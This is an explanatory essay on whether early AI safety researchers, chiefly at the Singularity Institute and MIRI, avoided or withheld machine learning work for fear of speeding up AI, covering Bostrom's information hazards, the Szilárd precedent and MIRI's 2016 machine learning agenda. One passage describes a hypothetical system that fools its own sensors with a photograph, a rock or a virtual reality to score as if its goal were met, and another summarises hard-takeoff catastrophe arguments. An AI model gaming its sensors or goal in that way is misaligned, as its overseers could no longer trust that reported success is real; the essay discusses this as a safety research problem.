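# Fear of speeding up AI as a reason safety researchers avoided hands-on machine learning

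## What researchers feared, and how avoidance differs from neglect

AI safety research tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm, up to and including human extinction. Since the field began around 2000, some of its researchers have worried that their own discoveries might help someone else build a powerful system sooner, before anyone knew how to control it. Because of this worry, a few stayed out of machine learning (building systems that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules), did the work but kept the results to themselves, or avoided calling attention to how fast the technology was moving.

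The worry is relevant to why the people most concerned about advanced AI ran very few experiments on neural networks until about 2016 or 2017, even though these networks were already succeeding. In 2012 a neural network, a learning system made of many layers of simple numerical units, won ImageNet, a yearly contest in recognizing the contents of photographs, by a wide margin. By March 2016 a Google DeepMind program had used neural networks to defeat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues listed safety questions that researchers could study on existing learning systems, is dated July 2016 in AI Impacts' *List of sources arguing for existential risk from AI* (2022). At Oxford, the research fellow Owain Evans led two papers that year that joined machine learning and AI safety, according to the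 Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016*. The field was tiny in any case. By the count in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, the largest technical group at the end of 2016 was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit with seven research fellows. DeepMind probably came second, with three to four full-time posts, most of them new.

One possible explanation for the lack of hands-on work is deliberate avoidance, in which researchers refrained from doing, publishing or publicizing machine learning work because it might speed up AI. Neglect covers every other reason. A researcher may have thought that experiments on the weak networks of 2013 would teach nothing about the systems of 2040, may not have known how to train a network, or may have had no money for the computers. Avoidance and neglect look the same to an outsider, who sees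 no experiments in either case. If avoidance explains the gap, the field lost years of experiments to its caution. If neglect explains it, caution prevented far fewer experiments than people on either side of the argument tend to assume, and also did less to keep AI from speeding up.

### How safety work could bring dangerous AI sooner

Researchers feared that publishing what they learned from studying a model, even to make it safer, could speed up AI. Engineers elsewhere, who might have no interest in safety, could use the findings to train a stronger model, or an equally strong one for less money. Dangerous systems would then arrive earlier, leaving everyone who works on safety less time. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a trained model, might have this effect. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* acknowledges that many people regard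 it as essential to safety, but agrees with critics that it can also help people build more capable systems.

Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems able to do more, whatever its purpose. Someone who reduces a translation program's errors is doing capabilities research, even if their aim is to prevent dangerous misunderstandings. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* offers a similar working definition that covers both better performance on existing tasks and success at new ones.

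A capabilities externality is an advance in general AI ability that comes as a side effect of safety work. Suppose a researcher wants an image classifier to notice when a picture is unlike anything in its training data. More accurate classifiers tend to be better at this, so the researcher can raise the safety score by building a better classifier, but that also improves general ability. The researcher could instead keep the same classifier and find a better way to detect uncertainty in its output, which does little to make the system more powerful. Similarly, a model makes fewer false statements if it knows more, which is a capability, or if it reports its doubts honestly, which is much closer to pure safety. The textbook chapter *Safety and General Capabilities* advises safety researchers to monitor the externalities of their work. The most prominent real example of such an externality,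 according to *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs.

Timelines are estimates of when human-level or stronger AI will exist. Someone who expects it in 2040 has shorter timelines than someone who expects it in 2080. People in the field also say that work "shortens timelines" when it makes such AI arrive sooner.

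A project that speeds up AI leaves less time for safety research, but it can still be worth doing if it advances that research by more than the time lost. In a made-up example, suppose safety researchers need 20 more years at their present pace and dangerous AI is 15 years away, which leaves them five years short. An extra project that accomplishes one year's worth of safety work and brings dangerous AI three months closer would cut the shortfall to four years and three months. If the same project brought dangerous AI two years closer, the shortfall would grow to six years. Nobody has a good way to measure either the safety gain or the lost time in years.

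The usual reply to this fear is that somebody else will make the discovery anyway. In *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a safety researcher calls this the best argument for not worrying much, and guesses that somebody else would need about six months. If so, publishing today brings dangerous AI forward by at most six months, and probably by far less, since a powerful system depends on many other discoveries. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* adds reasons to expect many rivals: capabilities work makes money, firms compete over it, and many researchers find it more fun.

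The reply is strong for an incremental result that many laboratories are pursuing, but much weaker for the kind of unusual idea that some safety researchers hoped to have and nobody else is close to. In *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, the same researcher finds a reasonable case for secrecy at MIRI because it works outside the mainstream. The researcher also questions the confidence of people who had stopped worrying. Nobody, to the researcher's knowledge, had examined the question thoroughly, and anyone who wants to continue a project has a strong incentive to find the reassuring answer convincing.

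### Bostrom's two ideas

Much of the vocabulary for this fear comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is an example. Under this definition, good research can be hazardous because it is correct.

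Bostrom sorted such hazards by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the viral sequence or the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which is enough for a competent developer to work out the rest; sometimes just showing that something is possible encourages others to try it. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent idea that is already public, which saves an adversary from searching through countless ways to do harm. All three have counterparts in AI: the code for a training method, the insight behind it, and a prominent announcement that the method works extremely well.

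Bostrom used the term "development hazard" for cases where progress in a field increases what people can do, with bad consequences that do not depend on any existing rivalry. His main example was the physics that led to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and he named artificial intelligence among the fields where something similar might happen. This category best fits the fear of the safety researchers, who worried less about terrorists reading their papers than about well-meaning engineers reading them.

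Bostrom's typology is not advice to keep quiet. He set aside the question of how common or serious these harms are compared with the benefits of information, and he thought that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist. He also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress information tend to draw attention to it. But he described a milder response than censorship, which is to invest less in discovering and spreading certain kinds of information, as a safety researcher does by staying out of machine learning.

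The other idea, differential technological development, is nine years older. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom assumed that a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop. But people can influence how fast various technologies develop, and perhaps in which order. He argued that they should therefore try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. In biology, this means promoting vaccines, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. He thought developments that help attack and defence equally are neutral for security unless a responsible country makes them first.

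Applied to AI, Bostrom's principle favours safety work that does not increase AI's general ability. It does not imply that AI as a whole should be delayed, and in 2002 Bostrom did not think it should. In the same pages, he listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies especially worth promoting. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that having it early would help with other threats, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. Someone who avoids machine learning because of the principle must therefore also believe that a few more years before powerful AI would allow enough safety progress to outweigh any harm from the delay. Many safety researchers came to believe this.

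### Three kinds of restraint

A researcher worried about speeding up AI can decline to do the work, do it without publishing, or avoid drawing attention to AI progress. People often group these together as caution, but they affect the supply of experiments quite differently.

Declining to do the work is the only response to this fear that directly prevents experiments. If a researcher decides in 2014 not to train neural networks for fear of what the results might enable, neither the researcher nor anyone else gets those results.

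Researchers who keep their work secret still train models, break them, and learn from them, but they tell only a few colleagues. MIRI's 2018 decision not to publish by default was this kind of restraint. The harm to research comes later and indirectly. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects aimed at the long-term future, listed several such harms in a digest of writing on information hazards: a closed culture stifles progress, isolated workers lose sight of the overall goal, and talented people do not enter a field that looks empty. The last of these can substantially reduce the number of experiments, but only by keeping new people out, and it takes years. Secrecy also distorts the evidence, because an unpublished experiment looks the same in the public literature as one that nobody ran. Anyone who counts papers will therefore overestimate inactivity.

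Keeping quiet about AI progress has even less to do with avoiding experiments. A researcher who refuses to tell journalists, investors or government officials how impressive the latest system is can still run experiments every day and publish the results in a dry tone in a specialist venue. The silence is meant to avoid what Bostrom called an attention hazard, in this case a rush of money and ambition into AI. The drawback, again, is fewer recruits, because the news that attracts investors also attracts people who might have worked on safety.

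Nonlinear's digest suggests deciding how to handle a finding by asking first how potent it is, meaning how large an effect it could have, and then how soon others would discover it anyway. If its potency is low, there is no reason to hold back. If its potency is high but others are close behind, it makes more sense to control how people use the finding than to hide it. Withholding a finding, or never looking for it, is justified only if it is potent and others would be slow to reach it. By this standard, declining to work on neural networks at all is crude, because it assumes that every possible result meets both conditions before anyone has seen one.

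### Telling avoidance from neglect

Motives are hard to establish years afterwards, especially when one of the candidates is flattering. "We held back because the work was dangerous" is a better story than "we thought neural networks were a dead end", and a person may come to believe it sincerely. Three questions help:

1. Did the person or organization state the fear at the time?
2. Did the restraint come before the delay that it is meant to explain?
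3. Would the person otherwise have done safety experiments on neural networks?

A statement from the time is better evidence than a later recollection. Researchers already had the terms to describe this fear, since both of Bostrom's papers came out before the neural network success of 2012. A clear statement from 2013 is good evidence of avoidance, but silence is only weak evidence of neglect, because someone who fears drawing attention to AI has a reason not to explain the fear in public.

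A secrecy rule from 2018 cannot explain why almost nobody was running safety experiments in 2014. The rule may have slowed later work. It may instead have formalized a much older habit, but that habit would need separate evidence.

Most claims of avoidance are hard to establish because they depend on what the person would have done without the fear. A mathematician who had never trained a network, and who expected advanced AI to come from some other direction, would probably have kept proving theorems whether or not they feared speeding it up. Concern for reputation could also keep researchers away. Bostrom pointed out that serious academics may shun a subject because it attracts cranks, or may retreat into excessive formalism, which cranks find harder to imitate. He was writing about research in general, but a young computer scientist in 2013 who stayed out of discussions of AI catastrophe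 to protect their career would be a case of neglect, however worried they were in private.

Some people who had the skills did hold back, but from capabilities projects rather than safety experiments. In *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a researcher reports passing up ambitious projects out of concern about advancing capabilities, and says that each time someone else did the project soon afterwards. This is very direct evidence that the fear changed behaviour, although it is a recollection. The projects might have been very good for the researcher's career, and giving them up may have lost the safety field some standing among machine learning researchers. But the field did not lose a safety experiment, unless the skills and reputation from those projects would later have gone into one.

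## The Singularity Institute's reserve about AI designs, 2000 to 2013

In July 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist aged 20, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, renamed MIRI in 2013, with Brian and Sabine Atkins. They meant to build AI themselves. Until 2006, the Institute stated in its tax filings that its main purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky called an AI "Friendly" if its goals would stay good for people even as it rewrote its own program.

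At first the Institute hid very little. Between 1998 and 2000 Yudkowsky released several versions of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a design for a mind of human level or above. *Creating Friendly AI* followed in 2001, and a draft paper on the organization of general intelligence in 2002. The Institute also started work on Flare, a programming language for building AI, but cancelled it in 2003. People who feared speeding up AI would be unlikely to have done this, but Yudkowsky's view of the danger was still forming. The *Timeline* dates his realization that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality to somewhere between 2000 and 2003.

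The Institute did give some thought in those years to which AI work to encourage. In the contents list of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky put a minus sign beside "relinquishment" (giving the technology up) and a plus sign beside "selective support" (backing some projects and not others). By 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, and his colleague Anna Salamon were arguing in *Intelligence Explosion* that progress on AI safety should outpace progress on AI capability, so that the first superhuman AI would be safe. This was Bostrom's differential technological development applied to AI research. It gives researchers a priority but doesn't settle which findings, if any, they should keep to themselves.

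### Why a builder would keep secrets

The case for secrecy depended on what the Institute meant to do with its results. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote that whoever worked out a theory of Friendliness could use it to build a safe AI directly or spread it so that other developers were more likely to build safely. Karnofsky thought the Institute's wider argument skipped important steps, but the choice he described was real, because spreading the theory required publishing it, while a group planning to build its own AI would help competitors with any useful idea it released.

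A theory of how to build a safe AI would probably also explain a good deal about how to build AI in general, so it would be hard to publish only the harmless parts. Suppose the Institute had found both an efficient way for a machine to make plans and a way to keep the machine's goals fixed while it improved itself. A less careful company with more programmers and faster computers could have copied the planning method, ignored the work on goals, and used the Institute's research to build advanced AI first.

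One supporter of the plan also argued that a small team could hold itself to very high standards of proof and could stop if it failed to show that a design was safe. In a large open project, no single person can stop the work, and anyone who disagrees with a decision to stop can continue from what has been published.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often debated the Institute's strategy, doubted that secrecy was enough. He pointed out that research on Friendly AI might raise the risk of the unfriendly kind, and suggested that nobody should do it. One person who replied to him conceded that the research might raise the risk within any given number of years, but argued that it also lowered the risk of never solving the problem at all. He or she recalled putting the chance of never solving it at about 95% if people did the research before anyone could copy a human brain into a computer, and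 about 97% if they did not. These were guesses, and the gain of two percentage points was small, while the harm was unmeasured. But the exchange shows that people around the Institute had stated the fear of speeding up AI clearly, and had applied it to safety research as well as to ordinary AI projects.

At the end of this period, it was still unsettled whether the Institute would build anything. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should think mainly about building its own Friendly AI, perhaps with another organization, or about producing public goods (research that anyone could use). An organization unsure of the answer has some reason to delay publishing its ideas, because publication cannot be undone.

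### The exchange under "Pascal's Muggle"

The most informative statement about secrecy from these years is a May 2013 reply in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), a post about how an AI should treat tiny probabilities of enormous consequences.

In the puzzle, a stranger asks for five dollars and promises to use it to save N lives, where N is unimaginably large. An AI that maximizes expected value multiplies N by the probability that the stranger is telling the truth. Writing down a gigantic N takes only a few symbols, so N can easily grow faster than that probability shrinks, and the AI pays. Yudkowsky considered a "leverage penalty", which he credited to the economist Robin Hanson. Very few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of N others, so the AI should start with a probability of roughly 1/N that it is in that position. The expected number of lives saved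 is then about one, however large N is.

As a result, if the stranger tears open the sky and the AI counts that as billion-to-one evidence for the stranger's claim, the probability that the claim is true rises only to a billion divided by N, which is still practically zero. Yet the expected number of lives saved is now a billion, so the AI hands over the money even though it is still almost certain that the stranger is lying. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI in this situation should reconsider its starting assumptions. He asked readers to look for flaws in the proposal, and later changed his description of the problem from "semi-open" to "wide-open".

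One reader, who liked the post enough to send MIRI five dollars, had gathered that Yudkowsky thought a lot of this work was too dangerous to describe in public, and hoped to see more of the fun problems. Yudkowsky almost certainly wrote the reply himself, since its writer knows the reasons for MIRI's secrecy and somebody responded by mentioning the hero of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. He wrote that it was "not 'a lot'", and that the reason for not sharing was to give Friendly AI projects a long-term advantage over other attempts at general AI. That would be impossible, he wrote, if his side shared every line of research until it became dangerous. As far as he knew, "no present-day knowledge is imminently dangerous".

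A reader then suggested in the thread that about $50,000 a year would pay a good science writer to explain the research. Someone replying on MIRI's behalf said that $100,000 a year would probably pay for a full-time writer, but doubted that MIRI could find the right person. The same person added that danger was almost never the obstacle and that writing things up is simply hard. A former news editor of a programming magazine offered to find candidates, but calculated that even at one article a week, each would have to bring in more than $2,000 in donations to cover the salary.

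The exchange is better evidence of avoidance than most because it was written at the time, five years before the formal policy of 2018, and it confirms that MIRI deliberately kept some research private so that less careful projects would not catch up. The remark that nothing was yet dangerous does not contradict this. A group that wants to be ahead in research that will matter in ten years has to stop sharing it while it is still harmless. A reader could therefore take the thread as proof that MIRI's habit of secrecy extended well beyond dangerous results.

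But according to the same replies, that habit had very little effect. If danger was almost never the reason for leaving something unwritten, then most of MIRI's unpublished work in 2013 went unpublished because MIRI lacked the time and a good writer. The thread is also about sharing work, and nobody in it mentions an experiment that MIRI declined to run.

A denial of this kind is not conclusive, because someone who did hold dangerous knowledge might well say that there was none. The reader who brought up the Harry Potter novel was making this point about plausible deniability. However, there is independent support for the explanation that writing things up took too much work. In 2010 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on related subjects, looked for a clear statement of the Institute's central argument about the danger of AI. He concluded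 that anyone who wanted one would have to construct it. The Institute badly wanted people to accept that argument and had nothing to gain by hiding it. If it had not managed to write that argument down properly, its technical notes could plausibly have gone unpublished for the same reason.

There may not have been many such notes. In the October 2013 conversation, a staff member told Open Philanthropy that MIRI had spent most of its history on strategic research, community-building and rationality training, which other groups had since taken over.

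The Institute also did little to avoid drawing attention to AI. From 2006 to 2012 it held the Singularity Summit, a yearly public conference. By one account, Shane Legg first came across the idea of general AI in a talk that Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, after Yudkowsky had introduced the founders to Peter Thiel, an investor who had also given money to the Institute. According to a recent defence of the Institute, its plan to build an AI probably hurried nobody, but its publicity may well have brought powerful AI closer while also creating the field of AI safety. If so, the Institute's largest contribution to speeding up AI in its early years came from talks and introductions, and keeping designs private did nothing to prevent it.

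### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

Goertzel, a critic of the Institute, was chairman of Novamente, a company trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. He had also founded a series of conferences on AGI. In October 2010 he published an essay against what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that if he or anyone else succeeded in building advanced AGI, the human race would very probably come to an involuntary end. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also carried the essay on its website.

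He could find no full statement of the argument, so he assembled one. In his version, if somebody builds an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly architecture, it will probably improve itself very fast, which people in the field call a hard takeoff, and become far more intelligent than any human. Human values are complex and fragile, and most possible minds do not share them closely enough to keep people alive and happy, so the resulting mind will probably be a disaster for us.

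Goertzel agreed that the conclusion makes sense given the premises, but he did not accept the premises. He also questioned the word "provably", because a mathematical proof applies to the real world only under assumptions, and somebody has to judge whether those are reasonable. He asked whether that would be most scientists or the Institute itself. He accepted that advanced AGI carries significant risks, but named Hanson, Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil as people who knew the Institute's views well and did not share the Scary Idea. Readers doubted that he was right about Bostrom.

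The defenders' main reply was that Goertzel and similar researchers were working on how to make an AI intelligent, not on the separate problem of making it Friendly. Another reader observed that even if the Institute could contribute nothing directly, AGI researchers could help by not advancing capabilities. This was advice to deliberately avoid capabilities work, but it was meant for people like Goertzel, who were building AGI. A critic in the same discussions suspected that the Institute had first wanted to make a Friendly AI before anybody else because it could not trust others to do it, and had later realized that it might not be able to trust itself either.

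In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, from January 2012, Muehlhauser and Goertzel agreed that humanity was on a risky course but differed about what to do. Goertzel thought it sensible to keep building AI, and to do so in the open. His main project was OpenCog, an open-source effort to build AGI. By some accounts, the Institute helped OpenCog get started in 2008. If so, it was helping outsiders build general AI in public when Yudkowsky was already warning about the dangers, and its reserve about designs cannot have been a firm rule.

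### The physicist who tried to keep a secret

People who argue for secrecy in AI often cite Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who foresaw nuclear weapons years before anyone could make one. According to AI Impacts, by 1934 he had patented the nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction sets off more, and seen that it could be used in explosives. He offered the patent to the British military on condition that they keep it secret, and they had accepted by 1936. Using a patent to keep a secret looks odd, since patents normally make inventions public, and Grace asked a scholar of nuclear secrecy about this in 2014, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*.

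His better-known attempt came in 1939, just after the discovery that uranium atoms can split. Szilárd asked physicists in America and France not to publish how many neutrons each split releases, because that number determines whether a chain reaction can keep going. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. American physicists agreed to withhold such results in 1940, and Enrico Fermi then withheld a measurement showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists relied on a faulty measurement of their own and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians still argue about how much difference this made.

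MIRI commissioned a 72-page study of the story from the researcher Katja Grace. According to MIRI's announcement, *New report* (2015), the study aimed to check whether Szilárd had really predicted a disruptive technology and acted successfully to reduce the risk, and to see whether the episode had lessons for advanced AI. The study came too late to have inspired the earlier reserve, but it shows that MIRI took the precedent seriously enough to test it.

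The precedent fits the early Institute closely in one respect. Szilárd wanted the Allies to have the bomb before Germany did, so his secrecy protected a lead, as Yudkowsky's was meant to. But the circumstances were very different. Szilárd had a few specific results to hide from an enemy he could name, and within a year or so his colleagues had a war and a government to enforce their silence. A reader commenting on *Pascal's Muggle* made a similar point, without mentioning Szilárd, that a group can hide small, contained trade secrets but not a large body of knowledge that people must keep developing. Machine learning in 2013 was such a body of knowledge, spread across universities and companies in many countries, and the Institute had no result comparable to Fermi's graphite measurement.

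The physicists also lost influence by succeeding. Once the state had taken over the project, Szilárd and others who opposed using the bomb on Japanese cities could not prevent it. Toby Ord (2022), a philosopher at Oxford, suggests reading the history of the bomb as one traveller's account of a neighbouring country. It can warn of dangers that others might miss, but the bomb's development might have gone differently a second time, and AI is a different technology.

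### What the Institute thought of neural networks

The Institute ran no experiments on neural networks, but fear of speeding up AI can explain this only if the Institute thought such networks might lead to powerful AI. Most of what Yudkowsky wrote before 2013 suggests that he did not expect them to. In essays from 2008, he criticized the hope that builders could create intelligence by copying the brain's wiring without understanding why it works, and he complained that enthusiasts had promoted neural networks as the solution to every problem with older AI. He expected the decisive advances to come from understanding intelligence.

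He also thought that such networks were a poor foundation for a safe system. In a chapter for Bostrom and Milan Ćirković's book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he retold a story, possibly a legend, about army researchers who trained a network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. It did well until somebody noticed that the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the rest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. A safety researcher today would think it a good experiment to train a network on misleading pictures and look for a way to discover what it had really learned. For someone who wanted proof that an AI was Friendly before switching it on, the story was a reason to build AI some other way.

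The Institute's expectations about AI progress also gave it reason for reserve. In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson debated how fast AI would advance, and MIRI later published their exchanges as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky argued that a few deep insights might let a single AI improve itself and race ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson expected slower progress, with contributions from many competing groups. If a handful of ideas could decide the outcome, as Yudkowsky thought, it makes sense to guard them. Experiments on the weak learning systems of the day also look like a distraction, because the dangerous system would be built on insights that those systems lacked.

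The *Pascal's Muggle* thread came after a neural network won the ImageNet competition in 2012, when the methods behind that network were already public. Even so, the reply on MIRI's behalf was that no existing knowledge was imminently dangerous. Someone who avoided neural networks for fear of what they might soon become would probably not have written that.

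## MIRI's machine learning agenda and growing secrecy, 2015 to 2017

By 2016, MIRI was taking neural networks much more seriously. Since 2014 its researchers had concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematics of how an idealized mind should reason and make decisions. In May 2016, MIRI (2016) announced a second research programme to study what would follow if techniques like those then used in machine learning led to AGI. MIRI thought recent progress with neural networks suggested that fairly simple methods could be very powerful and general. Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, who made up half of its team, planned to spend most of their time on the new programme for at least a year.

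Taylor led the programme. In 2015, with a new master's degree from Stanford, she had turned down an offer from Google to do machine learning research and taken a lower-paid job at MIRI. She recalled in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) that she chose MIRI because she thought AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) was probably much more important than whatever she would do at Google.

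MIRI was willing to discuss the new subject publicly. In a strategy update that August, MIRI (2016) said one of its reasons for the programme was that it might encourage machine learning researchers to do more work on alignment. If MIRI had feared what those researchers would do with its ideas, it might have said less.

### The problems, and how few of them called for experiments

In July 2016 the team published its agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, in which Taylor, Yudkowsky, LaVictoire and Critch described eight open problems. They wanted solutions that would still work on systems far more capable than any in existence, and they had in mind very strong guarantees, such as a proof that a system will stop making significant mistakes after a certain period.

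One problem was how a learning system could detect that its training examples do not show how to classify a new case, and ask a person for help. Taylor and her co-authors illustrated this with the tank story Yudkowsky had told in 2008, but in their version the training pictures show Soviet tanks in sunshine and American tanks under cloud. A good system would detect that its training pictures included no American tanks in sunshine.

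They discussed an existing approach called "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning. Taylor explained it as a game in a talk that MIRI later published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017). The learner starts with a set of hypotheses H, one of which, h\*, is true. For each new input x, such as a picture, the correct answer is a probability, y = h\*(x). The learner can estimate y, but it loses the game if the estimate is wrong by more than a small margin ε. It can instead declare the case ambiguous, and a person then supplies a label. The learner has to avoid losing without asking for help too often.

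The learner does this by keeping every hypothesis that has done well so far and comparing their answers. Suppose ε is 0.1 and two hypotheses about the tanks remain, one based on tank type and the other on brightness. For an American tank in sunshine, the first might give a 95% probability that the tank is American and the second 5%. They differ by far more than ε, so the learner asks for the answer, which counts heavily against the brightness hypothesis. For a small finite set of hypotheses, or for simple linear ones, mathematicians can prove that the learner will very probably win. But the proof assumes that the true hypothesis is in the set from the start, and nobody knew an efficient method for anything as complicated as a neural network.

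Taylor was trying to do without that assumption. The system has a prior Q, which assigns a probability to each possible rule f for labelling inputs, and the true prior P is unknown. She assumed only that Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every f, where k is a fixed number. If k is 100, the system must assign a probability of at least 0.2% to a rule that has a 20% chance of being correct under P. She asked whether the system could perform almost as well as if it knew P. Early results suggested that in some settings it could, while avoiding catastrophic mistakes. She could do this machine learning research without training a network.

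Another problem was how to make a system pursue a goal in the world instead of a reading on its sensors. Suppose the goal is to put a sandwich in a room, and the system knows one state of the world, G, in which there certainly is one. Taylor and her co-authors proposed scoring any other state S by

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖²

where φ condenses a very detailed description of the world into a short list of numbers. The score is highest, at zero, when φ gives S and G the same numbers.

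Whether this works depends on φ. The system might put a printed photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale. Its sensors would then report the same thing as for a real sandwich, but moving the camera would reveal the paper. So if φ keeps the features that help to predict future observations, it should separate the fake from a real sandwich. A cleverer system could defeat this by feeding its own sensors a virtual reality in which every future observation fits a sandwich. The proposed remedy was to require φ to change only slowly over time. Just before entering the virtual reality, the system could still have looked and found no sandwich, so φ should place that moment far from G, and the next moment could not be close to it. The idea still needed formalizing, and the team wanted to study it both in theory and by experiment.

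The agenda's clearest call for experiments came under "mild optimization", the problem of getting a system to do a task well enough without pursuing it to extremes. Taylor had earlier proposed a "quantilizer", which picks at random from, say, the best 1% of its possible actions instead of always taking the best one. To test such methods, the agenda suggested building environments like old Atari games, with glitches that a clever player could exploit, and looking for methods that score well without using them. For the separate problem of getting a system to produce ordinary examples of a thing rather than bizarre ones, it suggested combining existing techniques and testing where they fail.

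Such proposals were rare. Most of the agenda was about finding definitions, theorems and statistical guarantees. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the post that launched the agenda, contrasted it with the more experimental approach of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The team working on the agenda was closer to machine learning than MIRI's agent foundations researchers, but it still mainly asked how to build a safe system in principle, even with unlimited computing power. A group that chose its questions this way would have run few experiments in 2016 whether or not it feared speeding up AI.

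### The end of the agenda

In August 2016, MIRI expected the programme to take about half of its research effort. It named five people who would work on the problems: Taylor, LaVictoire, Critch, Stuart Armstrong and Ryan Carey, a data scientist who was to join in September as an assistant research fellow. Two researchers already due to arrive would mostly work on agent foundations, and MIRI hoped to recruit more for the machine learning side after them. But that August it was advertising only one specialist research job, for a type theorist, an expert in a branch of logic used to check proofs and programs.

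The work then went more slowly than MIRI had hoped. Nate Soares, its executive director, scored progress in each area of research from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). MIRI put most of the machine learning agenda under "error tolerance" and "value specification", and Soares had predicted a 3 in both for 2016. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), from that spring, gave them a 1 and a 2, while an area of agent foundations that includes reasoning under logical uncertainty got a 5. For 2017 he predicted a 1 for both error tolerance and value specification. Soares was judging his own organization, and the programme had existed for only part of 2016. His predictions for 2017 also covered only public work and took into account the hours MIRI planned to spend, so they partly reflect a decision to do less.

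The spring update contained no separate plan for the machine learning agenda. By then, Taylor herself was working with two colleagues on how an idealized reasoning procedure might produce parts with harmful goals of their own, a question MIRI connected more closely with agent foundations.

MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported that research priorities had shifted somewhat to reflect the departure of Taylor and LaVictoire and the arrival of four new full-time researchers. At least two of the four, Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, had been assigned to agent foundations topics the previous summer. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) explained that MIRI still considered the machine learning problems highly important, and had held a workshop on them in 2017, but had found them "less obviously tractable" than its other research. The people working on them had moved on to other projects,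 on good terms.

MIRI did not say that it had dropped the agenda for fear of speeding up AI, or because the work had to be secret. A lack of money cannot explain the decision either. MIRI raised about $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times the previous year's total, and spent just under $2.1 million. It had estimated that it would spend $2.25 million, and the biggest reason it spent less was that the machine learning researchers left.

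A commenter on Soares's *MIRI update and fundraising case* (2016) described the agenda as a plan for a pessimistic scenario, in which little time remains before AGI and the technology is hardly better understood than the neural networks of the time. By the spring of 2017, as MIRI was losing the programme, it thought this scenario more likely than before. That would have given MIRI more reason to pursue the agenda if the work had seemed feasible and the team had stayed.

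### The spring of 2017

MIRI's senior staff came to expect AGI sooner because more money and talent were going into AI, leading companies now named AGI as their goal, and DeepMind's program had beaten the best human Go players without any great conceptual breakthrough. The change was moderate, and MIRI still gave a medium-to-high probability to nobody having developed AGI by 2035.

In the same update, MIRI announced that it would spend the year exploring some new directions in safety research. It did not yet know how much they would overlap with capabilities research, so it would keep this work private until at least late 2017. It wanted to reduce the risk of slightly shortening timelines and to spare researchers from having to weigh the dangers of every new result. MIRI added in a footnote that writing papers takes time, although the benefits are often worth it. It also favoured a general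 norm that research groups, when sufficiently unsure, withhold results that might hasten AGI unless there is a strong reason to share them.

This states the fear more directly than the replies under *Pascal's Muggle* did in 2013, when the concern was to stay ahead of other projects. By 2017 MIRI was worried about making AGI arrive sooner at all, and it said so while the private work was still at an early stage. It also acknowledged having done private research before, on a smaller scale.

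Yet MIRI took on more practical work as it became more secretive. In its spring update, it advertised for software engineers who could quickly build and test safety ideas related to machine learning. That summer it ran a trial in which candidates trained to become research engineers, and hired one of them. By December it wanted to hire about ten more research staff over the next two years, most of them software engineers. In 2018, MIRI described 2017 as the year it began projects that relied much more on hands-on programming and experimentation, and increasingly stopped disclosing its results. Its formal 2018 rule that results would stay internal by default grew out of this practice.

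### Taylor's account and the replies

In a 2021 post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, Taylor recalled working at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. She remembered somebody joking at a conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar, California, in early 2017 that a "short timelines bug" was going around. A prominent researcher was apparently persuading people that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 15 years. Leaders at MIRI and at CFAR, a closely connected organization that teaches reasoning skills, also came to expect it sooner. She wrote that MIRI became very secretive as a result.

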